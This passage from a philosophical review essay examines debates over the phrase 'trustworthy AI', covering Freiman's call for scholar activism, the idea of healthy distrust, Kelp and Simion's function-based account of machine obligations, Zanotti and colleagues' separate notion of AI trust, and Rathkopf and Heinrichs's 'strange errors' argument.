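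Later scholars who have looked at the question agree with Freiman. Isaac thinks the language of trustworthiness is too entrenched to change. *The epistemologies of trust*, a George Washington University paper by Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), finds that policy around the world has "coalesced" around trustworthy AI without widespread agreement on what it means. It attributes this to four worldviews: technocratic, where trust is a matter of measurement; relational, where it is a social contract; critical, where the question is who holds power; and pragmatic, where people check things for themselves in everyday ways. A phrase that means something different to each group can stay in use despite a philosopher's objection to one of its meanings. Joubin holds that trust is not a simple property of a machine, according to the Elliott School's *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026), yet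 she and her colleagues work within a university programme called the GW Trustworthy AI Initiative.

Freiman has not adopted "reliable AI" as a label for his own research either. On his McMaster profile, he says his current work concerns "Responsible AI", among other subjects.

Governments, unlike scholars, can change official vocabulary. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he withdrew one prominent use of the phrase in a day, although the risk management framework stayed in place. Freiman's prediction is therefore safer as a claim about what scholars can achieve than as a forecast that the phrase will last.

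### Distrust and scholar activism

Freiman thinks a campaign against the phrase "trustworthy AI" would fail, so he wants trust scholars to focus on the people and institutions behind AI. They could study how citizens come to trust those who build, maintain and audit the systems, and press for public involvement in decisions about development and funding. He also asks them to expose injustice, such as the concentration of the AI market in few hands or the use of AI to monitor and profile people. He wants them to draw attention to the views of communities that have had little say in shaping AI, including women, disabled people, Indigenous and Black people, and the poor.

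Freiman's later study of Israel's COVID-19 vaccination campaign illustrates the method. He separated several objects of trust and examined each, rather than asking whether people trusted the campaign as a whole. A hospital could use the same approach to understand why patients object to its scan-reading system, since some may doubt the manufacturer and others the hospital's management.

Distrust is important to the proposal. Following Braun and his colleagues, Freiman treats it as more than disappointment or broken trust, because it starts negotiations and draws attention to shifts in power. Suppose patients from a minority group refuse to let the system read their scans. Freiman would want someone to ask what the patients know, whose scans the company used and who decided that the results were good enough, rather than treat the refusal as a communication problem, as a manager might. Medicine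 has a precedent, described by the bioethicist De Proost, in which a "positive kind of distrust" helped to overcome the assumption that the doctor always knows best.

This is hard to reconcile with the argument against trusting machines, because if a machine is not a proper object of trust, it does not seem to be a proper object of distrust either. Viehoff makes a related criticism in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, arguing that accounts of trust restricted to agents limit people's ability to distrust things that are not agents. Freiman can reply that the patients distrust the company and the hospital, not the software. That works in this example, but it would not describe a patient who thinks well of everyone involved and still doubts the software. Freiman would have to say that this patient merely declines to rely on it.

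The rest of the proposal hardly depends on the conceptual argument. Someone who believes that machines can deserve trust may still want public deliberation, strong audits and a fairer distribution of power, and a philosopher could agree with Ryan on every point but have no interest in activism. The argument directs attention to people instead of machines, but it doesn't establish which people have too much power or what anyone should do about it. Freiman needs a view of social justice to answer those questions, and he assumes one without defending it.

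Freiman calls the combination of research and campaigning "scholar activism". His example is ForHumanity, an all-volunteer non-profit that wants everyone in the debate on AI to help build "a credible infrastructure of trust". In the conclusion, he says that trust scholars who care about communities and social justice *must* become activists if they wish to stay relevant.

There is a good case for some of this. Companies with clear interests of their own already take part in debates about AI, so those debates would not become neutral if scholars stayed out. Ethicists also cannot enforce their conclusions, as Freiman points out, and even a correct analysis protects patients only if someone acts on it. People affected by a technology often know about failures that its developers have missed, and someone has to tell those in charge.

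The main danger is to the research. A scholar who has publicly committed to a cause has a reason to overlook evidence against it, and readers who do not share the cause have a reason to discount the findings. This is a serious problem for scholars who study trust. Scholars may also end up speaking for communities that never chose them. And a company can use activism for ethics washing by inviting critics in, advertising their presence and changing nothing.

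These objections are stronger against campaigning for a fixed conclusion than against helping excluded people take part in decisions. Freiman's harm argument is a reason for caution. An activist who campaigned in 2022 against the word "trustworthy" because it shields companies would have been spreading a claim that Freiman had not tested, and experiments since then have given it little support. His "must" also does not follow from the rest of the paper, because a philosopher who helps legislators state clearly who is accountable for a missed tumour is doing relevant work, whether or not she is an activist.

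## How has the paper been cited, and how have others answered the case against the phrase?

The online repository PhilArchive has recorded at least 625 downloads of Freiman's paper, including 194 in one six-month period. One paper that draws on it is *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, a 2025 preprint by Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues from the universities of Bielefeld and Paderborn in Germany. They cite Freiman for the view that trust in artefacts is a category mistake, because people can put genuine trust only in other persons. They also quote his definition of reliance, mention the charge that "trustworthy AI" is a marketing ploy, and refer readers to Freiman for "a nuanced discussion" of that charge.

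The first citation makes Freiman sound like an advocate of a view that he mainly reports, and the words "category error" do not appear in his preprint. The recommendation is also slightly misleading, because Freiman sets the marketing charge aside to discuss the concept. He gives the background to the charge but does not judge whether it is right.

Other philosophers have made less use of the paper. Durán and Pozzi (2025) present *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* as the first survey of the philosophical positions on the subject, although Freiman had reviewed the sceptical side more than two years earlier. Their table of key concepts and literature cites Ryan on reliance and Sutrop for the view that trust in AI is really trust in its designers, but omits Freiman. This is understandable, since a survey has more reason to cite the original arguments than another review of them.

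No one seems to have published a reply to Freiman. The philosophers who defend the phrase at length answer Metzinger, Ryan or Baier instead. Their answers still matter for Freiman's paper because his warning about misplaced trust assumes that the argument against trusting machines is at least roughly right.

### Healthy distrust

Paaßen and colleagues think that guidelines for trustworthy AI rest on an unstated assumption that people will, and should, trust a system once it meets all the requirements. Their example is an imagined system that estimates a person's risk of future illness, which a health insurer uses to raise premiums or refuse cover. Independent agencies have certified the system, yet a customer may still have good reason to distrust it. The insurer makes more money if the scores are too high, which gives her a reason for suspicion even if they are accurate. She cannot see how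 the system arrives at a score. She may also believe that no machine should make such an important decision.

The example is a problem for the European guidelines whether or not machines can have goodwill. Better engineering would not remove the insurer's incentive. A defender of the guidelines could reply that the requirements cover transparency and accountability, so a properly certified system would address some of the customer's complaints. But certification could not address her objection to automating the decision at all.

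Paaßen and colleagues define healthy distrust as a careful or negative stance, partly rational and partly emotional, towards a particular use of AI in a particular social setting. They call it "healthy" because they think it can be the right response, and perhaps even a virtue. Like Freiman, they connect distrust with power. Freiman mostly wants scholars to learn from distrust, whereas Paaßen and colleagues also want ordinary people to cultivate it, for example through education in recognising questionable uses of AI.

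Paaßen and colleagues also argue that people can distrust a practice. Freiman's view has difficulty explaining a patient who thinks well of everyone at the hospital and still doubts the software. On their view, she can distrust the practice of letting software read scans unsupervised. A strict follower of Baier would object that a practice, like software, has no will. Paaßen and colleagues can accept this because they do not think distrust requires bad intentions. They observe that the reasons for distrusting AI typically arise where nobody means any harm.

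Their most radical point comes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished the risks that come with one's own decisions from dangers that come from outside. The insurer that adopts the scoring system takes a risk, but its customers, who had no say, face a danger. Luhmann linked trust only to risk, so on his view it makes no sense to ask the customers to trust the system. This argument would undermine much official talk of public trust in AI, even if machines were capable of goodwill, but it depends on a narrow use of "trust". Patients brought to hospital unconscious did not choose their surgeon, but they may still trust her when they wake up.

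Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that distrust has limits, because a person who distrusts one thing has to trust another. A doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis trusts her own experience, but the insurance customer has no comparable experience of risk models and may have no other insurer to go to. Distrust has drawbacks even when people can act on it. Psychologists have found that it makes people more alert to misinformation but also more likely to disbelieve what is true. Paaßen and colleagues therefore regard healthy distrust as a limited remedy that regulation has to supplement.

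It is less clear how to tell healthy distrust from ordinary distrust, particularly because they include unease that people cannot yet put into words. They suggest asking what the distrust is based on. That would separate a customer who knows the insurer's record from one who has heard a false rumour, but then whether distrust is healthy depends on the quality of the customer's evidence, and the unease adds little.

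### Can a machine have obligations?

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, answer four critics of an account they published the year before. They reject the first step of the argument against trusting machines, which says that trust involves expecting goodwill or commitment. In their view, being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and a machine can have obligations because it has a function. They compare it to a heart, which has the function of pumping blood and so should beat at a certain rate. Similarly, a program for detecting tumours should detect them, and the more strongly it is disposed to do so, the more trustworthy it is.

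One critic, Dong-yong Choi, objects that having a function does not oblige a thing to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion reply that the obligation is conditional. A satnav ought to guide drivers only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so one that nobody installs has not violated any obligation.

This explains when the obligation applies, but not why it is the kind of obligation that matters for trust. If a man's heart stops, it has failed to do what hearts should do, but it has not wronged him. Ryan could accept every claim about functions and still call the result a theory of reliability that includes a standard for what the machine is supposed to do.

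Kelp and Simion try to close this gap. Another critic, Fei Song, objected that on their account an AI could betray people. They are not sure that this follows, and they doubt that it would be absurd if it did. They borrow an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley about a colleague who always brings extra sandwiches to work. You can predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but he doesn't owe them to you, so if he comes without any, you can be disappointed but not betrayed. Kelp and Simion infer that trust differs from reliance because it involves an expectation about what someone *ought* to do. On their account, an AI's function supports such an expectation, so in that sense an AI could betray its users.

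The example shows that betrayal requires more than a failed prediction, but not that a broken norm is enough. Nickel also thinks people are entitled to a machine's performance, yet he finds blame and betrayal out of place when the machine fails.

Their appeal to ordinary speech is stronger. People say that they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's old one, which has not passed a safety test in years. If machines cannot be trusted, all these people are mistaken about their own attitudes, and the critics need to explain why. The critics answer that such talk is loose or refers indirectly to the makers and mechanics. But ordinary speech would not settle the matter for official documents. A driver can speak loosely about a car because her listeners know what she means, but an expert committee has time to choose its words and writes for readers who may not know what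 it means.

Kelp and Simion also argue that philosophers need an account on which trust in AI can be rational, because some AI systems diagnose certain cancers much better than doctors do, and people may refuse to rely on these systems if they don't trust them. The concern is serious, but a reason to want diagnostic AI to be trustworthy is not evidence that it is. A hospital could also address a patient's reluctance by showing her the system's error rates.

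### The recommender that does its job

YouTube's recommendation system is a harder case. Suppose that its function is to keep people watching, and that it does this superbly, partly by promoting conspiracy theories. J. Adam Carter, whose objection Kelp and Simion set out in their reply, argues that their account faces a dilemma. If every function creates obligations, the recommender counts as maximally trustworthy. If only functions of representing the world correctly do, as with a tumour detector, then a useful program for writing code could not count as trustworthy, because representing the world is not its function.

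Kelp and Simion accept that all functions count, so they say the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching but not at preventing conspiracy theories. In the same way, a man who promptly carries out the murders his boss orders is a trustworthy gang member. This is consistent, but it makes the word much less useful to the public. The gang member is trustworthy to his boss, but knowing this is of little use to his victims. A viewer who asks whether a recommender is trustworthy presumably wants to know whether it is safe for *her* to depend on it. Baier's account captures this better, because the goodwill that matters in it is towards the person who trusts.

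Rune Nyrup, who raised the same problem, has proposed a "modest anthropocentrism". He keeps the idea that trustworthiness means meeting obligations but says the obligations come from social practices. An AI that helps with diagnosis takes on a role like a human's in the practice of medicine, so the norms that should govern that role apply to it, even if it is not conscious or morally responsible. Nyrup's proposal reflects what patients care about better than the appeal to functions does, because medicine has standards that a manufacturer cannot change by designing a product for another purpose.

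Kelp and Simion doubt that it solves the problem, because the only aim of recommending videos may be to find things people will watch, and then the recommender still meets the standard. Nyrup has suggested defining social practices so that they benefit everyone or let people hold one another accountable. Kelp and Simion reply that recommending videos might then not count as a social practice. They add that factory machines also took over human roles, and that nobody thinks moral norms apply to them.

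Kelp and Simion's own answer is that moral norms govern how people use the recommender, including whether they modify it or use it at all, but have no bearing on how trustworthy it is. Freiman could agree with most of this. The remaining dispute is mainly over whether to call a machine that does its job "trustworthy", and Kelp and Simion's concession makes the label less informative about the questions that worry Freiman.

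Song thinks people should trust a whole network of humans and machines if the humans in it have goodwill and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion answer that a network can treat some groups unjustly even when every member means well and every machine works. This objection applies less to Freiman than to Song because Freiman is interested in power and injustice, but it shows that finding well-meaning people behind an AI system is not enough to establish that the system deserves confidence.

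### Two kinds of trust

In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (2023), Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues respond to what they call, after Metzinger, the "conceptual nonsense objection". They cite Metzinger and Ryan but not Freiman. They argue that trust in AI is a separate notion from trust between persons and has its own standard. They do not claim that present AI can meet the standard for trust between persons, because they grant that it has no motives, will or moral obligations.

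To find that standard, Zanotti and colleagues ask what the notion of trustworthy AI is for. The European guidelines use it to cover more than performance. A program that distinguishes cancerous from harmless skin marks as well as a dermatologist does in tests may still do worse on dark skin if its training images included too few dark-skinned patients. It may also be impossible to reconstruct how the program reached a diagnosis, and unclear who is responsible if the diagnosis is wrong. Zanotti and colleagues think "reliable" is too narrow, and want a word that covers fairness, transparency and human oversight as well as accuracy.

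Both kinds of trust require reliability and something ethical in addition, and both matter when people are vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome. If you climb a shaky ladder while a colleague holds it, her moral obligation not to let you fall gives you some assurance beyond her strength. Fairness and oversight are supposed to give a patient similar assurance about the skin program.

The proposal avoids the charge of nonsense by giving the word a clear definition, but it defines something other than the trust Ryan wrote about. He denied that AI can deserve the trust people place in one another, and Zanotti and colleagues agree. The skin example is also weaker than it looks, because a program that misses cancers on dark skin is *unreliable* for dark-skinned patients, as separate tests for each group would show. The questions about explanation and responsibility are better evidence that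 accuracy is not enough.

A critic might suggest stretching "reliable" to include ethical requirements instead. Zanotti and colleagues answer that this could turn ethics into something engineers handle at the design stage, and so take responsibility away from humans. But the same could happen with "trustworthy" if a company treats fairness and transparency as features to build in and advertise. Their better reply is that reliance, unlike trust, does not suggest risk and vulnerability.

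A new definition doesn't help a patient work out which kind of trust a brochure refers to, so Freiman's worry about the label remains. Zanotti and colleagues acknowledge that language can lead people to attribute human abilities to AI, but they treat this as largely a psychological problem and leave specific recommendations to later work.

### Strange errors and "reliable AI"

Rathkopf and Heinrichs reject the phrase "trustworthy AI" but do not think that measured reliability, as it stands, can replace it. Their paper appeared in January 2023, too soon after Freiman's to be a reply. They ask whether "trustworthy" could simply mean that a system's record justifies believing its output. In their example, an oncologist judges 950 of 1,000 cases correctly and an AI judges 990 correctly. When the two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy, it seems obvious that one should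 believe the AI.

They argue that this does not follow, because the count does not measure what the errors are like. They borrow a case from the philosopher Paul Humphreys in which a man called Roger is almost always right about whether a photograph shows a cube, but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. People who saw this would doubt that Roger knew what cubes were, however good his record. Image classifiers have made such mistakes. After researchers altered a photograph of a panda in ways that people could hardly see, a classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

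Rathkopf and Heinrichs call this kind of mistake a strange error. Something in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant causes the machine to give an answer that they would find wildly wrong. People can judge a human expert by a percentage without considering the nature of the errors, because they make similar errors themselves. Judging a machine the same way assumes that it errs as humans do, so the seemingly neutral percentage also depends on a human-centred assumption.

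Suppose each of the oncologist's 50 errors does one unit of harm. Eight of the AI's ten errors also do one unit each, but the other two are strange and do 30 units each. The AI then does more harm in total, 68 units to the oncologist's 50, although it makes a fifth as many errors.

Humphreys suggested a limit on how strange a model's outputs can be. A model passes only if its output for every possible input lies within a set distance of a correct description, with distance measured by experts' judgments of similarity. Rathkopf and Heinrichs see two difficulties with this test: nobody can be certain that a model passes, because nobody can test every input, and a strict limit might exclude a very accurate model in favour of one that makes more mistakes of a familiar kind.

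This is a good reason not to reduce "reliable AI" to a single percentage, but it is less damaging to Ryan and Hatherley's proposal than it may seem. Reliability includes predictability, and a system that occasionally mistakes a cube for a hippopotamus is not fully predictable. An engineer can also weigh errors by the harm they do, as in the calculation above. The panda and similar examples come from older image classifiers, so they do not show how often current systems make strange errors.

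Rathkopf and Heinrichs also think cultivating *distrust* of AI models would be a mistake, because distrust is as human-centred as trust. They recommend carefully studying a system's errors instead. Paaßen and colleagues could reply that their distrust concerns how an insurer uses a model, and that no study of the model's errors would reveal the insurer's motives.

Strange errors also complicate Freiman's advice to look for the people behind the machine. Suppose a diagnostic system misses a patient's tumour because of a pattern in the scan that no engineer could have anticipated. The developers are at fault if they tested the system carelessly or hid the possibility of such errors from the hospital. If they did neither, there may be nobody to blame for the mistake. Rathkopf and Heinrichs therefore want ways to compensate patients without having to find a culprit, while still holding careless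 developers and hospitals to account.
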